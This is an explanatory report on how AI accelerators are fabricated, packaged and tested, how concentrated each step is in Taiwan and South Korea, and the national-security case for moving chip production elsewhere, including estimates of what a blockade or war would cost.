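# Where AI accelerators are fabricated, packaged and tested: national security and the relocation of production

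## How an AI accelerator is made and where each step is done

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. It arrives at a data centre as a package of one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, mounted beside stacks of memory chips, which supply the data. People often call the whole package a chip. Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest outside China. None of the four owns a plant that could make one, so they rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, which are companies that fabricate chips designed by others. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan.

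China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. This is the main reason governments in Washington, Tokyo and Brussels treat the location of chip plants as a national security matter and have put money and political effort into moving some production elsewhere. *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, follows the usual official division of production into three stages: design, the manufacture of chips on wafers, and assembly, testing and packaging. The last stage gets little attention for most chips, but it was the first to run short of capacity for accelerators.

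### From wafer to rack

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator is a convenient example because Nvidia (2026) announced on May 31 that systems built around it were ramping up to full production. Each Rubin package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 of these packages as the Vera Rubin NVL72.

Work starts in a fab, a factory that makes circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of one circuit layer onto the film, etch along the pattern and lay down new material. They repeat this for each layer, over many hundreds of operations, until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers. A machine can print an area of at most 33 by 26 millimetres at a time,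 which is why Nvidia joins two dies instead of making a single larger one.

TSMC makes Rubin's logic on its 3-nanometre node (a node is a generation of fabrication technology). Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip production, puts the cost of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000. TSMC gets a few dozen accelerator dies from each wafer. Fabs for this work cost tens of billions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, adds that they also need hard-to-copy know-how to produce enough working dies to be profitable.

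The time a wafer spends in the fab is less well documented than one might expect. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) relies on a 2021 account from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, which gives an average of about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Newer nodes tend to need more steps, so the time has probably not fallen much. It is also hard to shorten, because the layers have to be added in order. AI tools have raised equipment throughput by 3 to 5 percent in some fab applications, but the same paper points out that such a gain need not bring forward the delivery date of any particular chip.

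Wafer test takes place before the wafer is cut. A tester lowers a card of fine needles onto each die, runs signals through the circuits and records which dies work. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies typically pass at advanced nodes. The share falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. After the test, a saw separates the dies. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and foundries share the work with specialist test contractors.

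Meanwhile, the memory is made elsewhere, usually in South Korea. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts as wafers of ordinary memory cells. The maker thins the dies, runs vertical metal connections through them, and stacks twelve or sixteen of them on a base die, the bottom chip, which links the stack to the processor. A finished stack takes roughly half a year to make, counting from the first wafer step. The three companies that make HBM at scale are SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company whose advanced memory plants are mostly in Taiwan and Japan.

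*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) places Samsung's HBM packaging in South Korea's South Chungcheong province and SK hynix's production in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. It also reports that 22 percent of the country's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, so not every stack goes straight to Taiwan. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the current generation, on its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*), but SK hynix announced in 2024 that it would use Taiwan's TSMC for that part.

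One maker's stacks cannot simply replace another's, because a customer has to approve each supplier's memory for use with its own processor. According to the market research firm TrendForce, cited by 권, problems with data signals in SK hynix's HBM4 delayed customer approval in 2026 and pushed volume production into the third quarter.

TSMC joins the logic dies and the memory at an advanced packaging line, at very fine spacing so that they work as one device. Its process is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and final test together take about eight weeks.

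Final test is the last electrical check before an accelerator leaves the chip industry. A machine presses the package into a socket and runs it at different temperatures, voltages and speeds, looking for faults that wafer test missed or that packaging introduced, such as a broken link to one memory stack. Some parts also go through burn-in, hours of running under stress that make weak units fail in the factory rather than at the customer's site. The test results also determine how the packages that pass are sold. A package that runs fast on little power can go into the top product, and one with a few defective processing blocks may still be sold with those blocks switched off. Designers plan for this. The main version of Nvidia's H100, two generations older than Rubin, shipped with 132 of its die's 144 processing blocks enabled.

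Public information about who tests AI accelerators is incomplete. Nvidia names TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC as its key wafer and chip partners in Taiwan for Rubin, but does not say what each one does. SPIL is a packaging and test contractor in the ASE group, Kinsus and UMTC (Unimicron) make the small boards that packages sit on, and KYEC is a test specialist that the Taiwanese trade press generally identifies as the main final tester of Nvidia's accelerators. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing and packaging to outside partners, according to Epoch AI. Google has long worked with Broadcom, while Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house designers. How AMD has its accelerators tested is less well documented.

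Workers and robots then mount the packages on circuit boards, add ordinary processors, networking and liquid cooling, and slide the finished trays into a rack. Taiwanese companies lead this step too. Nvidia names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec, and more than a million rack components come together across 25 factory sites on the island. But these firms build in many countries, and Nvidia counts over 350 factories in 30 countries in Rubin's supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that assembly time had dropped from two hours to five minutes. Bruyas (2026), reporting for the broadcaster TVBS, took this to mean a whole rack, though a single tray seems more likely.

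Fabrication, wafer test and packaging together take 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to finished accelerator, excluding time in queues. Rack assembly adds very little to that total.

### Why packaging became a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers that losing one supplier stops everything that depends on the step. Packaging did not use to be a chokepoint. For decades it meant attaching a die to a small board, connecting it and sealing it, and low-margin contractors across Asia competed for the work.

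AI accelerators now move too much data to and from memory for the wiring on an ordinary package board. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* lists 1.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a Rubin rack, which works out to about 22 terabytes per second for each package. Moving that much data takes thousands of very short connections per memory stack, and the copper lines on an ordinary board are too coarse to fit that many.

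CoWoS gets around this by adding an interposer, a thin sheet with extremely fine wiring. TSMC makes the interposer and sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on top of it, joined through microscopic solder bumps. Signals between logic and memory run sideways through the interposer, while power and outside connections run down through it to the substrate, the small board underneath. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* describes three versions: CoWoS-S uses one piece of silicon, CoWoS-R uses layers of fine wiring without the silicon sheet, and CoWoS-L sets small silicon bridges into an organic base only where dies connect to each other. Rubin uses CoWoS-L, which warps less and allows larger packages.

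Conventional packaging cannot reach the necessary density of connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so an ordinary packaging plant can't take the overflow. Making an interposer and mounting chips on it requires lithography, etching and clean rooms, so the plant looks more like an older wafer fab than a traditional assembly hall. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months. Equipment suppliers told Domino Theory, a news site covering Taiwan, that packages keep getting larger and need more wiring layers, and that fewer companies can make them as a result.

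Competing processes include Intel's EMIB, Samsung's I-Cube and ASE's own versions. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that packaging contractors working with TSMC are adding capacity too. But a designer can't switch processes partway through developing a product, because the layout of the dies and the package depends on the process that will join them.

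Packaging comes late, when the parts are already expensive, and a finished package is very hard to take apart. If one part is dead or one joint fails, the good parts are usually scrapped too. Suppose each of Rubin's ten main parts attaches correctly 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. All ten succeed with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so about one package in ten is scrapped. Getting to 98 percent requires each attachment to succeed 99.8 percent of the time. TSMC seems to have managed something like this, since *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) put CoWoS yields above 98 percent in May.

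Testing dies beforehand helps, but no test is perfect. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) has a simple formula for this. If a share Y of dies is good and the test gives the right answer with probability t, the share that passes is

Yt + (1 − Y)(1 − t)

where the second term counts bad dies that slip through. Take 70 percent good dies and a test that is right 95 percent of the time. Then 68 percent of dies pass, and about one in 45 of those is bad. In a package with two logic dies, that alone ruins more than 4 percent of packages before anything has gone wrong in assembly.

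More testing saves money only up to a point. *CATCH* (2025) models the cost of multi-die systems, including one with sixteen small 3-nanometre dies on an interposer. For that system, tests that caught only half the faults gave the worst result, because so many good dies were scrapped along with undetected bad ones. The cheapest option caught 95 percent of faults, and further testing cost more than it saved.

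Larger packages make all of this harder. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) modelled the effect of doubling the size of an accelerator's package. Interposer yield fell from about 65 percent to 43.5 percent, and final assembly yield fell from about 89 percent to 78.6 percent. The decline is more believable than the specific yields, which look pessimistic next to TSMC's reported 98 percent. The model also appears to assume a one-piece interposer, which CoWoS-L avoids.

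When a package fails, most of the money lost is the cost of the chips inside it. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging in 2025 and more than four times as much, $38.5 billion, on the logic and memory that went into those packages.

All this matters more because TSMC had little spare CoWoS capacity when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It had offered CoWoS since the early 2010s, but demand had been fairly modest. Epoch AI puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Even as capacity grew, the four designers used 98 percent of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next. Their share of advanced logic wafers was around a tenth, because phones and PCs use those as well. A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, but there was no other large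 group of CoWoS customers to outbid.

The main bottleneck has shifted since then. CoWoS supply eased during 2025 while HBM supply tightened, and by the fourth quarter the four designers were taking 97 percent of the world's HBM. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hard to identify a single bottleneck. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, described TSMC's two newest nodes and its packaging as all in short supply.

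### How concentrated each step is

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every supplier's market share. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry. TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which contributes 8,100 (90 squared) to that layer's score. The remaining 10 percent would add at most 100, if a single rival held all of it. The score is what a market of about 1.2 equal-sized firms would produce (10,000 divided by the index). Cloud computing, which attracts far more antitrust attention, scores 1,410.

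Newer data allow the same sum for other steps. In TrendForce's ranking for the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5 percent of the foundry market, Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, and the foundries ranked below them had smaller shares (金融界, *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高*, 2026).

| Step | Largest supplier | Period | Index | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC, about 90% (range 85–95%) | 2024–25 | about 8,100 | Epoch AI |
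| All foundry work, old nodes included | TSMC, 72.5% | Q2 2026 | about 5,350 | 金融界 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, 50% | Q2 2026 | about 3,900 | 박 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | about 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 2025 | 10,000 | Akimitsu |

Some of these numbers are better supported than others. An executive at the equipment maker C Sun also gave Domino Theory a figure of 90 percent for the packaging share, but that is an industry rule of thumb, and the contractors' expansion may already be reducing the share. Epoch AI's share for advanced logic is an assumption with a range around it, based on figures analysts commonly cite.

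Memory is changing fastest. Akimitsu's figure for HBM is 4,174, based on 2025 data in which SK hynix had 57 percent of the market. By the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's share had fallen to 50 percent, with Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). The investment bank Bernstein then estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung had passed SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion.

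That is healthy competition for a buyer negotiating prices, but it is much less reassuring for someone worried about a war in Korea. Counting the two Korean companies as one supplier raises the second-quarter index from about 3,900 to about 7,200. A lot of writing on this subject switches between an index by firm and an index by country without distinguishing them, although they measure different things.

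The widely quoted figure that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips is based on factory capacity in 2019, when "leading-edge" meant anything below 10 nanometres. Accelerators have since moved to 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, but Akimitsu repeats the figure in a table of 2025 market shares, citing a 2021 source. Epoch AI's figure of 85 to 95 percent covers the right nodes, but it is TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's. TSMC is the only firm making such chips in Taiwan, and its first Arizona fab is now in volume production, so Taiwan's share must be somewhat below TSMC's. The public evidence suggests that Taiwan's share is around 90 percent, probably a little less, but doesn't allow a more precise estimate.

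Customers of the Arizona fab also still depend on Taiwan. When Nvidia announced the fab's first Blackwell wafers (Blackwell is the generation before Rubin), the chips still had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging, Domino Theory reported.

### Four different security concerns

People who call this supply chain a security problem can mean at least four things, and building a factory in a new place may help with one but not another.

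The most discussed risk is losing supply because of a war, a blockade or an earthquake. Akimitsu points out that price is the wrong thing to watch here. When an input's price rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to that input's share of total cost. CoWoS made up about 16 percent of the big designers' component spending in 2025, so doubling its price would have added about 16 percent to the component bill, which such keen buyers would surely have paid. Without CoWoS, there would have been almost no accelerators at any price. A line that restarts from blank wafers also delivers nothing for about half a year.

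Chips that do arrive may have been tampered with. Someone with access to the design files, the fab, the package or the test programme could add a hidden circuit, weaken a security feature or let a faulty part through. This risk depends much more on who handles the chip than on how many suppliers there are. Military buyers care about it most. Congress has set aside $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave, which GAO describes as a secure supply of leading-edge chips for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

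Theft or diversion can give chips, or the knowledge behind them, to people who should not have them, even when the chips are sound and plentiful. An employee might take process secrets to a competitor, or a middleman might resell finished accelerators to a buyer excluded by export rules.

Whoever controls a step that others can't replace can threaten to withhold it, and the threat alone may be enough to coerce them. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. The United States has used the same kind of power against China. When new US rules on exports of HBM were about to take effect in December 2024, Chinese companies rushed to stockpile it, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month.

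## The case for moving production out of Taiwan

On December 4, 2026, President Donald Trump went to Phoenix for the groundbreaking of the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona campus. Joe Biden had visited the site as president in 2022, while TSMC was building the first factory. Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) puts TSMC's American pledges at $265 billion. Biden's administration awarded the company $6.6 billion in grants, while Trump prefers to threaten tariffs. But both presidents wanted American companies to depend less on Taiwan, for much the same reasons.

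Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, ranked America's reliance on Taiwanese chips among its greatest vulnerabilities (Mickle, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, New York Times). Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, often points out that Taiwan is 9,500 miles from the United States and 80 miles from China (Business Today, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that a blockade of the island would bring an "economic apocalypse" (Hürriyet Daily News).

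Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97 percent in that speech, and Lutnick has used both 95 and 99 percent. The evidence supports a figure nearer 90 percent. The lower figure makes little difference to the argument, since losing 90 percent of supply would be almost as bad as losing all of it.

### How the argument runs

AI matters to economic and military power, and it needs a steady supply of new accelerators. That supply depends on a single island, Taiwan, which China claims. Replacement plants take years to build, so a country that waits for a crisis before starting will be too late.

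*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most ambitious account of why AI matters. It argues that once AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, money spent on chips buys labour. A country's output would then depend less on its population and more on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The paper also argues that AI could lead to a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's infrastructure, or to sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines.

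The military part is speculative, and the paper presents it as a possibility. But a government that expects AI to be a large part of its economy has reason to worry about its accelerators, even if it doesn't believe in superweapons.

If Taiwan stopped producing accelerators, those already in data centres would keep working, but it would become impossible to add more and, later, to replace old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would still be disastrous because it would weaken the West's position relative to China. China has been spending the equivalent of a CHIPS Act every year on its own chip industry, so it could keep adding chips while the West got almost none. In their view, an invasion could turn a decisive Western lead into a decisive Chinese one. The outcome would depend a lot on how much Chinese plants could produce during a war, when they would also be short of imported materials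 and equipment.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that many analysts put the probability of an invasion of Taiwan in double digits over the next decade, though they cite no survey for this. Double-digit estimates can differ widely. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over a decade means about 1 percent a year, and a 40 percent chance means about 5 percent a year.

US officials have often given more specific dates. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become apparent within six years. In July 2023 the director of the CIA and the director of national intelligence told the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that, based on its military spending, China could move on Taiwan in 2027. Mickle reports that many defence planners doubted China could act so soon. Bloomberg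 Economics (2026) judged in February that war was probably not imminent but that the risk was rising.

Chip executives raised a different objection when officials first briefed them in 2021. They asked why Xi Jinping would take Taiwan if it would wreck China's own economy. A few months later, Sullivan answered by pointing to Ukraine, which Russia had just invaded at great economic cost to itself. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks economic damage makes war impossible, but we can't tell from it how much the damage lowers the odds.

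There is better evidence that replacements take years. TSMC first bought land in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start mass production there in 2024, but moved the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists several such delays. In 2021, Samsung announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, that would start production in 2024, but by late 2023 it had delayed full-scale production to 2025. Micron moved the opening of its first plant in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. Among projects with CHIPS Act awards, the latest expected completion date is October 2033.

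Those schedules are for peacetime, when TSMC could bring in engineers from Taiwan and equipment makers could ship to Arizona without also having to meet emergency demand from the rest of the world. A company that began building after an invasion would have neither advantage, so advocates argue that a country has to relocate production in advance, as insurance.

The US government makes a somewhat different case. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, that put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, the law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. The commerce secretary had found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires. He listed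 radar, missile guidance, power grids, nuclear reactors and pacemakers among the things that need them. The proclamation has one paragraph on accelerators, with the finding that importing AI chips for data centres threatens national security when the imports do not help to build up the American supply chain.

The proclamation mentions neither Taiwan nor China. The problem it describes is dependence on imports in general, and by that reasoning a chip from Japan or Germany is as much of a threat as one from Taiwan. The omission may be diplomatic, since the United States was negotiating with Taiwan at the time. Still, someone mainly worried about an invasion of Taiwan should find the proclamation too broad, because a second plant in Germany would help protect the chip supply in an invasion even though it wouldn't reduce American dependence on imports.

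### Coercion through chokepoints

China might also get what it wants by threatening supply, without fighting a war. Akimitsu traces the main stages of the theory behind this worry. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can gain political power over smaller partners by steering trade towards them until they need it much more than the large state does, and then threatening to stop.

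In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Payments, data and components tend to flow through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of those points can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. A government with authority over a foundry could in principle demand its order book and learn who is buying which chips, and how many.

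The theory fits Taiwan imperfectly, because China has no legal authority over TSMC and can't refuse an export licence for an Nvidia chip the way it can for gallium. But it might use its navy to disrupt the island's trade. Bloomberg Economics describes a scenario in which Beijing announces a new customs authority that must inspect every shipment to or from Taiwan. Inspections could be quick one month and slow the next. Each delay would be too small to justify a war but would still affect buyers of accelerators.

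Hirschman's argument also depends on who would be hurt more. By the available estimates, China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States if Taiwan's chips disappeared, which weakens the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that total output is the wrong measure, because the West buys far more of Taiwan's accelerators than China does and would lose more of its future AI capability. This disagreement matters more than the choice of theory. The threat is weak if leaders in Beijing care mostly about growth, but it could be quite strong if they expect AI to decide the balance of power.

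Nusca (2025), in *U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside*, reports an interview in which Lutnick gave leverage for Washington as a reason for making more chips at home. But Hirschman's reasoning also applies to allies, since a European or Japanese buyer who switches from a Taiwanese plant to an American one becomes less exposed to Beijing and more exposed to Washington.

### What a blockade or war might cost

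The most detailed recent estimate, published by Bloomberg Economics in February 2026, puts the cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its output, Japan 14.7 percent, China 11 percent, the European Union 10.9 percent and the United States 6.6 percent. For Taiwan itself, Bloomberg assumed a loss of 40 percent, based on other modern wars.

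The economists added up damage from chip shortages, lost trade and financial panic. To estimate the damage from chip shortages, they started with factory capacity in 2024, when Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic and 31 percent for less advanced chips. They assumed that industries using chips would cut production in line with the drop in supply, and traced the damage to other industries with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If carmakers build fewer cars, for example, steelmakers sell less steel.

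Their assumptions for a blockade are much milder than for a war:

| Assumption | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | down 60% | down 75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries | down 30% | down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | stops completely |
| US allies' tariffs on China | 25% | 50% |
| Jump in financial uncertainty | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |

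In the war case, China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's supply of older types of chip, and ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity. An earlier version of the study, summarised in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5 percent and a war by about 10 percent. The estimate for a war has barely changed in two years, despite the AI boom.

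The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that production falls in step with chip supply. Past disruptions give that assumption some support, though it sounds extreme because a chip is a tiny part of the cost of a car. In early 2021 the average wait for chips rose from 12 weeks to 17, and the global car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in sales that year, according to a chapter from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study of natural disasters in which customers suffered most when the damaged supplier made something specific that they couldn't easily buy elsewhere. The economists add that if chip-dependent production stopped altogether, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output. Stockpiles would lower the estimate.

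Some of the other choices are for convenience. The economists think a few months of fighting is plausible but count a full year so the result can be compared with their other studies. They assume the war stays in Asia and the Pacific, with no nuclear weapons and no attacks on the American or Chinese homelands. They also leave out cuts to China's exports of critical minerals and magnets, which would hurt the United States further.

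An older study projected a larger loss for America. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. The report, which stayed confidential until Mickle obtained it, projected that US output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to last several months.

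Oddly, McKinsey estimated a larger American loss from losing the chips alone than Bloomberg's economists did for a whole war. The two teams must have made very different assumptions about how well companies could cope without the chips, but outsiders can't check because McKinsey's method isn't public. The industry commissioned McKinsey's study, with the Biden administration's encouragement, in the same year that Congress was deciding on chip subsidies. The study could still be right, but its origins are a reason to put more weight on Bloomberg's published model.

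Military planners use war games to find gaps in each side's forces and to see how fighting might escalate or end. War games don't normally estimate lost output, but their scenarios are still useful for thinking about duration. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a joint project with the German Marshall Fund, gave its contributors two hypothetical conflicts set between 2026 and 2030.

In the minor scenario, Chinese ships try to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, American warships escort merchant vessels through, and both sides back down after several weeks and dozens of deaths. In the major scenario, China invades Taiwan and fires missiles at US forces in Japan and Guam, then withdraws after several months, having lost about 100,000 of its own personnel. Both scenarios are assumptions for comparing costs to China, not forecasts.

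A company with several months of chips in stock could survive a quarantine of a few weeks. Accelerator buyers may have smaller stocks, because they have been installing chips about as fast as they can get them. The invasion would outlast most stockpiles even though China loses, and nobody knows what condition the fabs would be in afterwards.

Relocation would prevent only part of this damage. At a 1 percent yearly risk, a $10.6 trillion loss has an expected cost of about $106 billion a year, while the CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion in total for building plants. Comparing these figures overstates the value of the subsidies, because much of the loss would remain even if more American fabs removed the chip shortage. When an industry suffers both a chip shortage and lost exports, Bloomberg's economists count only the larger of the two. Without the shortage, many industries would still lose their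 exports, and the financial panic would still come.

Accelerators are also only part of the chip shortage. Much of the modelled damage comes from cars, machinery and household electronics, which often use older chips, so quoting the full $10 trillion figure in support of an accelerator plant overstates the case. By the Congressional Research Service's count, about 59 percent of CHIPS Act awards went to leading-edge logic and another 20 percent to leading-edge memory. Projects for current-generation and mature chips got about 10 percent. This split is defensible, because more countries make the older chips and buyers can replace them more easily.

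### All of it in America, or spread among allies

Everyone in this camp wants less production in Taiwan. They disagree about where it should go.

In September 2025 Lutnick demanded that plants in the United States supply half of American demand for chips, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). A year later he said that Taiwan had agreed to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States, according to Chen and Chi's *Lutnick*, a report for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus. The two targets measure different things, though people tend to treat them as versions of one goal. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, so half of its demand is about an eighth of world output. For the most advanced logic chips, 40 percent of Taiwan's production would be about a quarter of world capacity, even on Bloomberg Economics'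 low estimate of Taiwan's share.

TSMC plans 12 facilities in the United States, including packaging plants as well as wafer fabs, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

The strongest reason for a country to make everything at home is that it might have to fight a war. Lutnick made this point when an interviewer raised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. He asked how America would get the chips out if 95 percent of them were there, by plane or by boat. KEYT, a Californian television station, quoted him as saying that with half of its supply at home, America would have "the capacity to do what we need to do". Many Taiwanese worry that an America with its own chips would be less willing to come to their aid.

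Others would spread production more widely. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary calls Taiwan 'world's biggest single point of failure'* reports that Bessent urged in 2025 that several friendly regions share it, although by January 2026 he was emphasising production in the United States. The Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on chip supply chains formalised in January 2026, also leans towards spreading production. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists 14 signatories as of April, including South Korea, which makes most HBM, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Japan, Singapore, India and the Philippines have also signed. Taiwan supports the declaration but is not listed as a signatory.

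This approach uses existing skills. South Korea already makes memory, and Southeast Asia has packaged ordinary chips for decades. An unnamed Taiwanese official quoted by Quartz argued that each country has its own strengths and no single nation needs to control every technology. That is partly a plea to keep production in Taiwan, but a Japanese or Dutch official could make the same argument just as sincerely.

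Hendrycks and colleagues fall between the two positions. They want nations to build accelerator plants inside their own territories, with subsidies to cover the extra cost. The result is onshoring if only the United States does this, but diversification, at a much higher total cost, if Japan, South Korea and several European countries do it too.

The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, the last chapter of a 2023 book on the United States, China and Taiwan, proposes a more modest approach in which Washington would subsidise a limited amount of new capacity in fields such as advanced chipmaking and packaging. It also proposes judging the CHIPS Act mainly by how far the law lowers the short-term cost of a sudden disruption. That seems a better test than a percentage of demand, because planners would have to consider which shortages would hurt most. It may also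 be the only realistic test for now. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future, and thinks the United States would probably need decades to develop similar advantages.

### Why spreading production can add risk

Suppose that each country has a 5 percent chance each year of an event that closes all its chip plants, and that an event in one country doesn't change the odds in another. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, and is at the high end of what people believe about Taiwan.

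If two countries can each do a step, that step stops completely only when both are hit. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the 5 percent risk with one country.

If the logic, the memory and the packaging that an accelerator needs are each done in a different country with no backup, a disruption in any of the three countries stops production. The chance that all three avoid a disruption that year is 0.95 cubed, or about 86 percent, so the chance of a stoppage is about 14 percent. This is nearly three times the 5 percent risk of leaving all three steps in one country.

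| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly chance that no accelerators come out |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps in one country | 0.05 | 5% |
| One step in each of three countries | 1 − 0.95³ | 14.3% |
| Three countries, with each step in a different pair | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ | 0.7% |
| All three steps in each of two countries | 0.05² | 0.25% |

Spreading production among allies can be very safe if they can replace each other's output, but quite dangerous if they only divide the work. Much of today's supply chain is the dangerous kind, since losing either Taiwan or South Korea would stop nearly all production.

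By the same calculation, a fab alone helps little. As long as the AI chips from TSMC's Arizona plant can be packaged only in Taiwan, losing Taiwan would cut off those chips too, and the 5 percent figure does not change. A fully American supply chain would also need domestic memory, and Micron's New York plant is not due until 2030.

The arithmetic also understates the cost of duplication, because it assumes that either site could supply everyone. If a company instead splits its existing production in half, total loss becomes very unlikely, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 5 percent to 9.75 percent, and average lost output doesn't change. Splitting production is worthwhile for a buyer who could get by on half. A buyer who wants the full benefit has to pay for plants that sit partly idle in normal years, which few chip companies would do voluntarily.

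The calculation's weakest assumption is that the risks are independent. That is roughly right for earthquakes, since one in Taiwan doesn't cause another in Arizona or Japan, but badly wrong for a war. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, a war over Taiwan also damages ports in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, and in the German Marshall Fund's invasion scenario, Chinese missiles hit US bases in Japan. If a war that closes Taiwan has an even chance of closing the second site too, the risk of losing both is about 2.5 percent a year, ten times the figure for independent risks. Backup plants in Japan or Malaysia are therefore good insurance against an earthquake but rather poor insurance against war, the danger that worries governments most. Plants in Arizona or Germany would protect better against a war.

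A chain split between countries is less fragile than the table implies when the countries' risks are linked. If the only risk were a war that closed Taiwan, South Korea and Japan at once, putting a step in each would carry a 5 percent risk rather than 14 percent. The 14 percent figure applies best to unrelated accidents, such as a strike in one country and a flood in another.

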